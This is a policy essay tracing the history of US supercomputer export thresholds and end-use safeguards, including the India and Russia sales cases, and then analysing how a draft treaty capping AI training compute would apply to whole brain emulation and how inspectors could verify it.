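At first the executive branch could change the thresholds freely, except that it had to agree on the supercomputer level with Japan. In 1990 the Commerce Department promised to review that level every year, but the 195 MTOPS threshold from the 1991 agreement lasted until 1994. Silicon Graphics was already selling workstations above it in February 1993, when one of the company's employees complained to President Clinton during a visit. Goodman and colleagues observed that officials tended to postpone reviews until industry pressure became intense, and recommended a review at least every twelve months, using a published method.

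Congress made the thresholds harder to revise after learning that American computers had reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory and a Chinese military institute without licences. Under the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998, exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Several departments then had ten days to object, and if any did, the exporter needed a licence. Congress passed the law in 1997 and created the Cox Committee, which investigated technology transfers to China, in 1998, although McLoughlin and Fergusson describe the law as partly a response to that committee.

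The president could raise the 2,000 MTOPS level, but only after sending Congress a report and waiting 180 days. The report had to cover three subjects:

- whether computers up to the proposed level were available abroad
- what military uses they would have
- how those uses would affect national security

Because of the wait, the Clinton administration was soon announcing new increases around the time the previous ones took effect. In July 1999 it proposed raising the notification level to 6,500. On 1 February 2000 it announced both that this increase was coming into force and that the next would raise the level to 12,500. The second increase took effect on 14 August, and sixteen days later the administration announced another round.

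But the 180-day wait did less harm than the earlier delay. The 1995 study projected that the most powerful uncontrollable computer would improve by about a third each year, so a six-month wait put the threshold roughly 16% behind. The tier 3 levels fell much further behind because they were left unchanged from 1996 to 1999. In October 2000, Congress shortened a waiting period to 60 days. McLoughlin and Fergusson connect the change with moving countries between tiers, but the threshold increase of January 2002 took effect after 62 days, so the shorter wait seems to have applied to thresholds too.

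GAO repeatedly criticised the reasons for raising the thresholds. The 1996 increase went ahead without an analysis of what hostile countries would do with the computers, and the Defense Department official responsible told GAO that nobody had asked for one. The Department of Energy did not finish its nuclear assessment until June 1998. The department concluded that faster computers would help China's weapons programme most, particularly under a ban on testing, and that India and Pakistan could make better use of machines between 1,000 and 4,000 MTOPS now that they had data from their own tests.

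GAO could not assess the justification for the July 1999 increases because the administration relied on the terms "widely available" and "uncontrollable", which no policy, law or regulation clearly defined. The administration also had not said which security interests each threshold protected.

GAO's two complaints, that the government raised the thresholds without good reasons and that the thresholds did not work, are consistent. A computer's wide availability is a reason to think that controlling it will fail, but it does not show how much damage the computer could do in the wrong hands. Without knowing that, officials cannot tell whether to give up or try another method. The administration repeatedly assessed availability without assessing the potential damage. The 1998 study tried to assess both, and a Georgia Tech catalogue entry credits it with providing much of the basis for the 1999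 changes.

### Who wanted higher thresholds?

American computer companies thought that a threshold below the performance of ordinary servers cost them sales and protected nobody. During the Cold War the armed forces had paid for much computing research, but by the 1990s they were buying commercial products. The companies therefore argued that if export controls reduced their profits, they would spend less on research, foreign competitors would catch up, and the armed forces would eventually have worse equipment.

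Their opponents replied that some customers were too dangerous to supply, whatever the effect on trade. In a Senate debate in 2001, Jon Kyl said that countries threatening American security "should not be armed by the United States". Other senators cited reports that China had used supercomputers to improve its nuclear weapons. A faster computer could also let a nuclear state with test data run fewer tests, which would help it conceal its progress.

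The trade figures give the companies' case only limited support. In 2004 the United States exported $780 million of computers and components to China, about 3% of its worldwide exports of such goods. Licence applications for computer equipment, technology and software for China were worth only $35 million that fiscal year. But by then the threshold had already reached 190,000 MTOPS. Most new desktop computers that year scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so the 1996 thresholds would have covered many ordinary PCs.

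By 2001 the debate had moved from where to set the threshold to whether to use MTOPS at all. GAO, the Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, all recommended abandoning the metric but disagreed about what should replace it. The Defense Science Board preferred controls on software, which it considered more reliable. The Center thought no single number could measure a networked system and wanted to end the controls altogether. Defenders of MTOPS accepted that it was imperfect but said officials and companies needed some common standard.

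President Clinton agreed in January 2001 that the controls should end, but the 1998 act required him to keep them. In May 2003 the House of Representatives rejected a repeal of the act's computer provisions by 217 votes to 207. Congress had written the metric into law, so it stayed in force for years after most of the experts had abandoned it.

### What replaced MTOPS?

In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, the voluntary group of exporting countries that succeeded CoCom, adopted a new score called adjusted peak performance (APP). The Commerce Department added it to US export rules in April 2006.

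APP is simpler than CTP. It counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more, the kind that most scientific simulation uses. The formula multiplies each processor's peak rate by 0.9 if it is a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a long row of numbers, and by 0.3 if it is not, then adds the results. The unit is the weighted teraFLOP/s, or a trillion weighted operations per second. A sixteen-processor C90, a vector machine with a peak of about 15 billion FLOP/s, has an APP of about 0.014.

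Because APP gave ordinary processors a lower weight, business servers counted for less against the limit than specialised supercomputers did. But the limit was still a fixed number, and computers kept getting faster. McLoughlin and Fergusson had already reported the objection that changing the unit would only replace one measure of relative speed with another. The control level under APP started at 0.75, and governments had raised it to 70 by the early 2020s, a more than ninetyfold increase.

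### Have the thresholds for AI chips repeated the pattern?

In October 2022 the Commerce Department began to control exports of individual AI chips, mainly to China. It scores a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The original rule covered chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.

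Nvidia responded by designing chips to fit the rule. It sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, versions of its leading chips with slower connections. In October 2023 the department removed the connection test and added one based on a chip's performance relative to its area. Nvidia then produced the H20, which scored 2,368, just below one of the new limits of 2,400. Its fast memory made it useful for running AI models despite its low score. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20, and that summer it said it would grant some licences.

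Business servers passed the 1990s thresholds because companies wanted faster servers, whereas Nvidia deliberately made the A800, H800 and H20 slower to stay within the chip export limits. The government also responded at first by tightening those limits, rather than relaxing them as it had in the 1990s.

The older pattern of ordinary PC parts passing the threshold did recur once. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, scores about 5,300 and went on sale in October 2022, the same month the government chose 4,800 as the threshold. The 2023 rule restricted exports of the card to China, so Nvidia made a slower version for Chinese gamers.

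In January 2026 the Commerce Department relaxed its policy for China without raising the 4,800 threshold. It had previously presumed that it would refuse licences for chips above that level, but it now agreed to consider each application on its merits if the chip scored below 21,000 and its memory speed was under a set limit. This covered Nvidia's H200, which has the same score as the H100 but faster memory. The government still required a licence for these chips, whereas in the 1990s it had mostly responded to commercial pressure by raising the threshold so that fewer sales needed one.

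## How were permitted uses of exported supercomputers checked?

A foreign buyer could still get a computer above the threshold by telling the US government what it was for and accepting conditions on its use. The buyer signed a security safeguard plan that set out these conditions. The written plans were thorough, but US officials did little to check whether buyers followed them. An exemption for brain emulation would raise the same problem, because a cluster that simulates neurons can also run AI.

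### How did a buyer get permission?

The exporter, usually the manufacturer, applied to the Commerce Department for a licence. The application had to identify the buyer, the intended use and anyone who would use the computer remotely. Several departments reviewed it, and Commerce then told the exporter which conditions the buyer had to accept.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (formerly the Bureau of Export Administration) published guidance, *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*, that describes the procedure as it stood in about 2004. Most buyers in tier 3 countries, such as China, Russia and India, had to sign a plan if their computer exceeded the threshold. About 90% of licences for those countries carried the same standard plan, so the bureau encouraged exporters to get the buyer's signature before the bureau finished its review.

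Military buyers, universities and buyers of especially powerful machines usually needed their own government to certify the plan as well. The exporter could explain the process to foreign officials but could not handle the signed document. The buyer had to take it to a government agency, which passed it to the US embassy.

A standard plan saved time but included no method for telling permitted programs from forbidden ones, so the buyer's staff had to work that out for each machine.

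### What did the plan require?

The terms below come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans*, which gives the standard plan after a 2006 rule change. GAO described similar conditions in 1998.

The buyer could use the computer only for activities the bureau had approved. The plan also expressly banned some work, including the design of nuclear explosives, of missiles and drones that could deliver weapons of mass destruction, and of chemical or biological weapons plants. The buyer's security staff had to inspect programs "as necessary" and remove any that broke the conditions.

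**Who could log in.** The same staff approved each user, issued passwords and changed them often, at unpredictable intervals. Nationals of Cuba, Iran, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria needed US government permission to use the computer or even go near it. Commercial buyers only had to stop those nationals from programming it. Restricting access by nationality was an older practice. By 1985, Japan had refused about three dozen visa applications to keep people from communist countries away from its supercomputers, according to the State Department's *Domestic Safeguards for Supercomputers* (1985), the record of an interagency meeting.

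The plan distinguished using a computer from having "computational access" to it, which meant being able to create, load or execute a program. A bank clerk who entered a payment into an approved program didn't have computational access, but a student who could upload code did, even from another city. Buyers needed separate permission to give anyone computational access remotely. If remote users could run whatever they liked, someone at each of their sites might have to sign an addendum. A large company whose branches ran only business software needed just one plan.

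The computer had to run software that limited and logged each person's use and detected attempts to break in. The buyer kept the logs for at least two years.

The buyer's staff monitored security around the clock and checked the logs. The buyer also agreed to admit US officials at short notice, let them analyse any program on the computer, and let them compare the logs and the list of users with the licence. It had to report security breaches immediately to the exporter's representatives rather than to the government.

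The buyer needed permission to enlarge the computer, sell it or transfer it to another owner in the same country. The bureau judged an upgrade by the final configuration. In its example, a buyer with a 69,000 MTOPS system who wanted to add 140,000 MTOPS had to apply for the full 209,000. Each part alone was below the threshold of 190,000 then in force, so this rule stopped buyers from assembling a controlled computer out of two uncontrolled ones, as long as they or the exporter reported the first purchase.

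The buyer did almost all of the routine work and employed the people who guarded the computer and kept its logs. Those people could not be relied on to stop or report cheating by their employer, so the plan depended on the American inspections, or at least on the buyer expecting them.

### The monsoon computer

The best-documented sale under such conditions was to India, which wanted a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. In December 1986, the Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* reported that such a machine could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, while less powerful computers took more than 150 hours. American officials feared that the technology would reach the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier, or that India would use the computer to design nuclear weapons.

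The two governments spent about a year arguing over safeguards. Washington wanted Americans to operate the computer and to be able to inspect it without warning, and India objected that this infringed its sovereignty. The Americans had reportedly dropped both demands by the time negotiators reached a tentative agreement in December 1986. ThePrint's *Delayed rains, a supercomputer & Rajiv Gandhi under pressure* quotes a March 1987 letter to Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi in which President Reagan still made the sale conditional on an "appropriate safeguards agreement".

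Washington also insisted on a smaller machine. India had asked for a two-processor Cray X-MP/24, but in October 1987 it settled for a one-processor X-MP/14 at a price of $20 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. The next month, an Indian minister told parliament that the larger model was "not considered releasable" and that both models used identical processors, according to the Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U.S.A* (1987). Supplying the smaller model therefore limited how much computing India could do but did nothing to protect the technology from Soviet engineers.

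India's weather forecasting centre inaugurated the computer on 25 March 1989, according to NCMRWF, the centre itself. (Goodman and colleagues date the purchase to 1986, but that was the year of the tentative agreement. India signed the contract in 1988.)

The Americans did not allow space or nuclear research on the computer. *Fray over Cray*, a 1996 Indian magazine article by Martin and Raghuram, says the computer remained under "direct US security" until 1994. This is hard to reconcile with the report that Washington had given up on operating and inspecting it. The final agreement may have been stricter than the tentative one, or American staff may have guarded the computer without running it.

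Much of the burden fell on other Indian scientists. In 1992 the Times of India reported that aeronautical engineers had tried and failed to get access to the computer for urgent work on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. Cray officials cited the incident as evidence that safeguards worked, according to a 1993 news article by Stuart Auerbach, reprinted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery* (2021).

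The officials had a point, because the conditions did stop a forbidden use. But the engineers had asked openly, so the incident is weak evidence of whether the safeguards would have caught someone who lied. The weather centre was also easy to supervise, because it ran much the same forecasting job every day and a missile calculation would have stood out.

### The second Cray and PARAM

India ordered another Cray for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, where researchers would have used it for many purposes. Cray built the $10 million machine around 1990. The Bush administration then argued for two years over how to make sure nobody used it for nuclear weapons or missiles, and India gave up on the purchase in December 1992. In March 1993, the computer, whose design was eleven years old, was still at Cray's factory in Wisconsin. Nobody else wanted it, and engineers were using it to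 test spare parts.

By then India was making its own PARAM supercomputers. Auerbach presents them as a response to the licensing battles. The dates suggest that the first battle mattered more, because India founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), which built PARAM, in 1988, before the weather computer arrived. The government gave the project $10 million, and its engineers linked as many as 256 small, readily available computers. A PARAM cost about $350,000. Auerbach reported that the latest model was 28 times as powerful as the Cray India had ordered for Bangalore.

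That comparison probably makes PARAM look better than it was. An engineer who had helped move the weather centre's forecasting programs to PARAM told Martin and Raghuram that its results were inexact and its performance unstable. He had since left C-DAC for Silicon Graphics, which by then owned Cray, and C-DAC's director disputed his account. But the weather centre reportedly planned to buy another Cray in 1996, and India's main nuclear research centre wanted one too, although both had access to Indian machines.

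Americans disagreed about whether delaying the Bangalore sale had been a mistake. An official of the US Chamber of Commerce called it "a horror story" for both trade and non-proliferation, because India could use PARAM in its nuclear programme without any conditions. Gary Milhollin, who directed the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a research group that campaigned against such sales, thought the policy was vindicated because India had needed to build its own machine. *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston 1998) reports another argument for the delay, that it held back India's covert work on nuclear weapons.

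That last claim is hard to test without knowing what Indian weapons designers would have done with the Cray. The loss of oversight is easier to establish, since GAO reported in 1998 that American officials later wanted to measure PARAM's performance but could not get access to one.

### How did American computers reach Russia's weapons laboratories?

In November 1995 Convex, an American manufacturer owned by Hewlett-Packard, applied to sell computers to Russia's two nuclear weapons laboratories, Chelyabinsk-70 and Arzamas-16. IBM applied to sell one to Arzamas-16 the following year. According to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Says “No” to Supercomputers for Russia’s Nuclear Weapon Labs*, the stated purposes were environmental modelling and nuclear safety. Convex said it was willing to adopt a security plan.

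In September 1996 Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's minister of atomic energy, wrote to the US energy secretary that the most powerful of the proposed machines would help to "confirm the reliability" of Russia's arsenal. After a White House meeting in October, the Commerce Department returned the applications without approving them. It said it could not get enough information from the buyer and the Russian government to be sure how they would use the computers.

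#### Silicon Graphics

While the government was turning down those applications, Silicon Graphics shipped four computers to Chelyabinsk-70 without applying for a licence. Johnston writes that press reports put these computers at about 4,500 MTOPS. The 1996 thresholds for Russia were 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and 7,000 for civilian ones, so the sale was lawful only if the buyer was civilian. The rules left the exporter to judge whether it was.

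The laboratory ordered the computers under its official name, the All-Russian Scientific Research Institute for Technical Physics. In a 1997 statement, Silicon Graphics said the buyer had declared that it would use them to model radioactive water pollution, model the atmosphere and research the safety of nuclear power plants. The company had concluded from this that it did not need a licence. Its chief executive, Edward McCracken, later said that "we were naïve here in Silicon Valley" not to recognise the name.

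He could have checked the laboratory's work in public sources. According to Wisconsin Project's *Testimony*, a 1995 Commerce Department guide to Russia's defence industry gave the laboratory's product line as the "development of nuclear weapons" and listed no civilian products. The laboratory's own website also mentioned its work on nuclear explosives.

The declared uses may have been partly true, since a weapons laboratory can also study pollution. That is why the rules covered end users as well as end uses. It is usually much easier to establish who has a computer than what it is used for, which the owner can change in minutes. In this case, the exporter did not apply even the easier end-user rule correctly.

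The distinction between civilian and military buyers was less useful in countries where the armed forces and civilian industry overlapped. In 1995 the State Department proposed requiring only "minimal safeguards" from buyers in China, India and Pakistan who promised a civilian use. One official objected that a civilian buyer in China or Russia was not really distinct from a military one, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Pentagon Urges Reduction in Controls on Supercomputers*.

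#### IBM

The IBM case involved deliberate concealment. Arms Control Today (1998) reports that IBM's subsidiary for Eastern Europe and Asia, with the help of two Russian companies, sold 16 computers to the Arzamas-16 weapons laboratory in September 1996 and another in November, for a total of $2.1 million. The Moscow office told headquarters that the machines were for oil-field research, according to court papers described in a press report that the Federation of American Scientists reproduces. An IBM employee later installed at least 16 of them there.

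A Commerce Department official said the subsidiary had first applied for a licence, then arranged the sale through several countries after the government refused. But the formal refusal came in October, a month after the sale of the first 16, so the order of events is not entirely clear.

Neither company had a licence, so none of their computers had a security safeguard plan. The US government found out about the sales only after Mikhailov announced in early 1997 that Russia had the machines and would use them to maintain its arsenal. Milhollin told Congress that the government would probably never have known if Mikhailov had not boasted about them.

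#### What did Russia say it had been promised?

Russian officials said the United States had broken a promise made during the test ban negotiations. In December 1996 one of them claimed that Washington had pledged two supercomputers in return for Russia's signature, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russians Cry "Foul" After Ban on Computer Sales*. Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Seek Compromise Over Disputed Computers* says American negotiators had only hinted in 1995 that computer technology would become available. The Acronym Institute records that a State Department spokesman replied in October 1997 that no American statement "could be fairly construed" as such a commitment. He said the United States had offered only unclassified scientific exchanges.

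The difference between a pledge and a hint weakens the Russian claim. The newspaper Izvestia made a better argument. According to Outlook India's *Access Denied*, it accused Washington of double standards, pointing out that the opportunity to simulate tests had been a key element of the test ban. The United States had accepted the ban on the understanding that its own laboratories would have supercomputers, then denied them to Russia's laboratories for the same work.

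The treaty did not ban simulation, but it also gave no country a right to buy computers. American export law could still keep Russia from getting American hardware for simulations. One rule can make an activity impractical even when another does not ban it.

#### The penalties

IBM's subsidiary pleaded guilty in July 1998. It received a criminal fine of $8.5 million and a civil penalty of $171,000, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *IBM East Europe/Asia Ltd. Fined $8.5 Million for Illegal Exports* (1998). Together, these came to about four times the price of the computers. The government also banned the subsidiary from exporting for two years but suspended the ban.

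The Commerce Department's *Don't Let This Happen to You!!!* (2003) reports that Silicon Graphics pleaded guilty in January 2003, more than six years after the shipments. The company paid a $1 million criminal fine and a $182,000 civil penalty that also covered violations involving other countries.

The IBM computers were not returned after the fines. The two governments later agreed to keep them in a civilian "open computing center" instead of the weapons laboratory, according to the Arms Control Association.

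### What could an inspector find out?

The defence act for fiscal year 1998, which Congress passed after the Russian sales, also ordered the Commerce Department to carry out a post-shipment verification for every computer above 2,000 MTOPS that went to a tier 3 country. A verification is a visit, usually by US officials, to the place where the computer is supposed to be. Exporters had 30 days after shipping each computer to report who had received it.

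Such visits had been rare. GAO found that embassy staff had made 20 in three years, and that special teams from Washington had made another 19 in 1997. China had bought 77 high-performance computers between January 1996 and September 1997, all without individual licences, but had allowed no visits. It reportedly agreed to them in June 1998. Britain, France and Germany carried out the checks themselves and sent Washington the results, rather than admit American inspectors.

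GAO thought the visits were useful for confirming that nobody had moved a computer. But the visits established very little about its use, because a computer running a weather forecast looks the same from the outside as one simulating a warhead. Scientists at the Department of Energy's laboratories said that a user could easily hide what a computer was doing, and that the inspectors had no specific training in computers. Johnston notes that GAO had complained in 1994 that embassies lacked technical expertise and used unsupervised foreign nationals for some checks.

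An expert could learn more by examining the data inside the computer, though GAO warned that this would be expensive and intrusive. Buyers who signed security safeguard plans had already agreed to that intrusion. But Commerce officials told GAO that they no longer reviewed usage logs, if they ever had, and that they had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. They considered exporters responsible for making sure buyers followed their plans.

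Exporters were badly placed to check how their computers were used, because they wanted to sell more to the same customers and some did not know who their customers were. GAO found one company that reported a reseller as the end user, and another that listed the end use of several computers as "resale".

The 1998 act required many more visits but did not make each one more informative. The visits had to cover every computer above 2,000 MTOPS, which by then included ordinary business servers.

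### When can a condition on purpose work?

Better inspectors would have helped only where an expert could tell permitted work from forbidden work. An article in The Washington Post opposing proposed sales to Brazil, Israel and India argued that the two would often look the same. The Brazilian company Embraer could lawfully calculate how air flows around an aircraft's nose and wings, but the calculations for a missile are basically the same. Researchers at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem could lawfully study nuclear fusion using the calculations needed to design a hydrogen bomb. In such cases, an inspector reading the logs would see an approved user running an approved type of program. The inspector would also have to understand the particular problem, and perhaps guess what the user meant to do with the answer.

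Officials also disagreed about whether having many users made a supercomputer harder or easier to safeguard. Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers* describes a dispute over a Cray supercomputer that Israeli universities would share over a network. One American official said that "safeguards are impossible with such wide access". Cray replied that weapons designers would not risk exposing secret programs on an open network. The Department of Energy found this persuasive enough to support the shared Cray. It opposed selling smaller computers to individual universities, where it thought secret work would be harder to detect.

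Both arguments seem sound. Sharing a computer makes its use harder for the authorities to check, because they have more programs to understand, but it also makes a secret project harder to hide from colleagues. A computer that one institution uses for one known program, like the weather centre's, avoids both problems.

If a permission depends on purpose, someone independent of both buyer and seller has to be able to read the programs and recognise a forbidden one. Otherwise, the permission in effect lets the buyer use the hardware for anything. The United States could enforce limits on a computer's size without reading any programs. India got a computer with one processor instead of two, and the United States could be sure of that before the machine left the factory.

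## How would present compute-cap proposals treat a brain emulation?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) contains the draft treaty with the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. The treaty would halt the development of more capable AI, possibly for decades. It has no clause on brain emulation, but its clauses on AI would cover most of what an emulation project does. The project would probably need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors to fit its model, and an emulation that could form new memories might reach a legal limit on its second day.

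The treaty would give most power to an Executive Council, which would start with two members, the United States and China. A technical body under a Director-General would do the everyday work, and either country could veto its decisions.

### Is an emulation AI?

The draft defines AI as a computational system that "performs tasks requiring cognition, planning, learning, or taking actions" in the physical, social or digital world. A working human emulation would do all of these things, whereas ordinary scientific simulations, such as those of warheads or monsoons, do none of them and so fall outside the definition.

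Partial emulations are harder to classify. The 2024 Fudan simulation did not come close to reproducing a person, so it was arguably not AI in this sense. A project could therefore start outside the definition and fall under it once it succeeded in reproducing a person.

Scher and colleagues admit that their definition may be too broad, because it could cover spellcheckers and image recognition. But they don't want to limit it to machine learning, since researchers might then make rapid progress with some other method. Emulation is another route to a thinking machine, so the same reasoning counts against leaving it out of the definition.

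An emulation of an ordinary person would not be a superintelligence, which the draft treaty defines as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. But the treaty's parties must assume that any project exceeding the training limits without authorisation is trying to build one. An emulation project that relied on a doubtful reading of the limits would therefore risk sanctions or, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on its computers.

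### Does a learning brain count as a training run?

The main limits apply to training runs:

- Anyone may carry out a run of up to 10^22 FLOP without approval.
- A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs approval and monitoring.
- The treaty bans runs above 10^24 FLOP.
- It also bans post-training, which means further training of a model after its initial training, above 10^23 FLOP.

A training run is any process that optimises an AI's parameters by "gradient-based or other search/learning methods". The parameters are the numbers that determine how information spreads through a neural network.

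Fitting an emulation to brain recordings almost certainly counts as training, because it is a search for good parameters. If it took more than 10^24 FLOP, the treaty would ban it. If it took between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve it in writing, so either side could block it. The technical body would review all the code and data, including the brain recordings. It could also ask for copies of the model at any stage, including the finished model, which would be a copy of someone's mind.

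Running the finished emulation is not training if its synapses never change. The five-compartment model in the 2025 emulation report has fixed synapses, so none of its parameters change as it runs. The draft restricts making models much more than using them, so researchers could probably run this kind of emulation on monitored chips.

An emulation that learns is the difficult case. Synapse strengths affect how signals spread through the brain, so they fit the draft treaty's description of a parameter, and its phrase "other search/learning methods" is broad. But the treaty covers processes that *optimise* parameters, and many synapses change by local rules, such as strengthening when two connected neurons fire together, without any overall target. However, brains also learn from rewards, and the draft lists reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns from rewards, as a kind of training.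 An inspector would probably treat a learning emulation as training, especially since the drafters worry about systems that become more capable with experience.

An emulation's learning might count as post-training, because it would take place after the initial fitting. According to their notes, the drafters intended the lower limit of 10^23 for models that already existed when the treaty took effect, but the clause applies to "any post-training run".

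### How soon would an emulation reach the limits?

An emulation that performs 10^18 operations a second, the top of the 2026 memo's range for an efficient program, would match the rated speed of about 1,000 H100s. That is roughly 60 times the threshold for a covered chip cluster. The emulation would perform 10^24 operations in a million seconds, or 11.6 days. A table by Scher and colleagues gives nearly the same figure, 11.7 days, for AI training on 1,000 H100-equivalents.

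This emulation would break the treaty on its twelfth day if its learning counted as training, or after 28 hours if it counted as post-training. Those times could be half as long for a program that uses 32-bit numbers, because the draft converts operations to their 16-bit equivalent whenever that gives a higher total, and one 32-bit operation might count as two 16-bit ones.

Because of its memory needs, a real project would use more chips than this, perhaps 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents. The extra chips would not bring the run closer to the treaty's limit, which applies to the operations a run performs, not its chips' capacity. But they would let the owner do more if he switched from emulation to AI. At half their rated speed, 20,000 H100-equivalents could complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in about 28 hours.

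El Capitan, the weapons supercomputer at Livermore, is equivalent to about 44,000 H100s, or 2,750 times the threshold. At half its 16-bit peak, it would perform 2.2 × 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^24 operations in just under 13 hours.

| Machine or program | Operations per second | Time to 10^22 | Time to 10^23 | Time to 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s training an AI model | 1.6 × 10^16 | 7 days | 10 weeks | 2 years |
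| Emulation, efficient program | 10^18 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 11.6 days |
| Emulation, 2025 five-compartment model | 1.4 × 10^19 | 12 minutes | 2 hours | 20 hours |
| El Capitan at half its 16-bit peak | 2.2 × 10^19 | 8 minutes | 1.3 hours | 13 hours |

The first row explains why the drafters chose 16 H100s. With that many chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, someone could reach the monitored range in a week but would need two years to reach the ban. (The row assumes 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and half the rated speed.)

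El Capitan's weapons simulations are not AI, so the training limits would not apply to them. But the draft gives "every supercomputer" as an example of a covered chip cluster, so governments would have to declare such machines and accept continuous monitoring of their use. The test ban has never required anything like this, so an AI treaty would bring the first inspections of American weapons simulation.

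A set of chips is also covered if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, however slowly it calculates. A human emulation needs several petabytes, more than a thousand times as much, so the machine running it would still be covered even if better programming greatly reduced the arithmetic. A fly or worm emulation fits on one graphics processor and would not be covered.

### Who could grant an exemption?

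Article IV of the draft lets the technical body authorise "carveouts" for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else the Director-General considers safe. A carveout could permit a supervised training run above 10^24 FLOP, or create a presumption of approval for a smaller one. The treaty's institutions could therefore exempt emulation without amending the treaty.

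A project that modelled epilepsy in part of a brain might qualify as medical technology. An emulation of a whole human mind fits that label poorly, so its makers would have to persuade the Director-General that it was safe. The article sets no criteria for safety and no minimum period for a carve-out, and the United States or China could veto any carve-out. Either might well use its veto if it thought the other was ahead in emulation.

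A carve-out would also lift only the training limits. The chips would stay under inspection, and the separate restrictions on research would still apply. Larger training runs may use only techniques on an approved list, and the article does not clearly waive that rule for carve-outs. Methods for fitting simulated neurons to brain recordings are unlikely to be on a list of AI techniques unless someone asks for them to be added.

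### How would inspectors check the chips?

Under Article VII, inspectors could use cameras, measure electricity, heat and network traffic, and rely on devices inside the chips. Operators might also have to declare which programs they ran, and inspectors could rerun some of them to see whether the results matched.

Rerunning would help most with an emulation, because it would give inspectors good evidence that the declared program was the one that ran. The supercomputer inspectors of the 1990s never had such evidence. But an operator could describe an AI program as a brain model, so someone would still have to read the code. Rerunning part of a human emulation would also mean running a second copy of the person for that period.

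*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. Seven included on-site inspectors, but only three included rerunning declared programs. Five included limits on how fast chips can exchange data, and two included limits on the chips' own speed or numerical precision.

Scher and colleagues include all of these. With 2025 algorithms, training an AI moves much more data between chips than running a trained model does. Inspectors could therefore connect the chips with slow cables, which would prevent training but still allow trained models to run. Slow cables could hamper an emulation too, because neurons constantly send signals to distant parts of the brain, which would be on different chips.

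If inspectors could restrict a machine to 64-bit arithmetic, it would still be good for simulating warheads but poor for training AI. Weapons programs and most other scientific simulations traditionally use 64-bit numbers, while AI works well with 16 bits or fewer. A brain emulation could also use 64-bit numbers, but they take up four times as much memory as 16-bit ones, and memory already determines how many chips an emulation needs. A precision limit could therefore allow emulation but make it impractical.

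Another measure, arithmetic intensity, might distinguish emulation from training without slowing the emulation down. It is the number of calculations a machine performs for each memory operation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes it as too complex to trigger a pause but potentially useful for secondary checks. AI training usually scores high because it multiplies large blocks of numbers and reuses each one many times. The memo's emulation would score low, with about eight operations per synapse update, but running a language model for a few users at a time also scores low. Inspectors could therefore use the measure to look for secret training, but not to tell whether the cluster was emulating one brain or running many copies of an existing AI.

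If the technical body cannot get enough assurance, the operator has to switch the chips off, and inspectors check that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on complete shutdown as the last resort that always works. A shutdown that is only an expense for most programs would interrupt an emulated person for an unknown length of time, although the operator might be able to save the emulation's state first.

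Article VII also lets the technical body inspect some sites less intrusively than others, depending on how likely they are to be used for AI and how sensitive they are for national security. A sensitive site might have more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreign inspectors. This provision is meant for military and intelligence computers. Under these criteria, El Capitan would probably be inspected less intrusively than a university's emulation cluster, even though El Capitan could train a larger AI model.

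#### Could someone hide an emulation?

A human emulation is fairly hard to hide because of its scale. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can usually find a computing site of 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws about 10 megawatts and needs unusually large cooling equipment for a building of its size. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and at 100 the facility fits in a twelve-metre container.

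The memo's range for one human emulation starts at 10,000 H100-equivalents, so most such clusters would be visible unless the owner disguised them. The satellite estimate relies on a single piece of open research, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Still, governments would usually know that an emulation cluster existed but would find it harder to learn what it was running.

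### Would the research itself be legal?

A project that stayed within every computing limit could still break Article VIII, which restricts research that would materially advance the world towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. The article permits and encourages research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, medical diagnosis and climate modelling, as long as that research does not advance "general cognitive capabilities".

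Research on a particular brain disease would usually qualify as a specific application. Whole brain emulation is harder to defend as one, because it aims to reproduce the general abilities of a human brain. Its supporters could argue that copying an existing mind does not bring superintelligence closer. But a copied mind could run faster than a living one, or in many copies, and what researchers learned from it might help AI developers.

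The drafters' notes list brain-inspired AI and connectomics (the mapping of the brain's wiring) among the fields that the treaty might later restrict if work in them seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. The notes are commentary and do not ban either field. They also say that people learn from far less data than today's AI systems, which suggests that much more efficient algorithms exist. The brain is an obvious place to look for such algorithms, which supports the worry that partial success in emulation would help AI.

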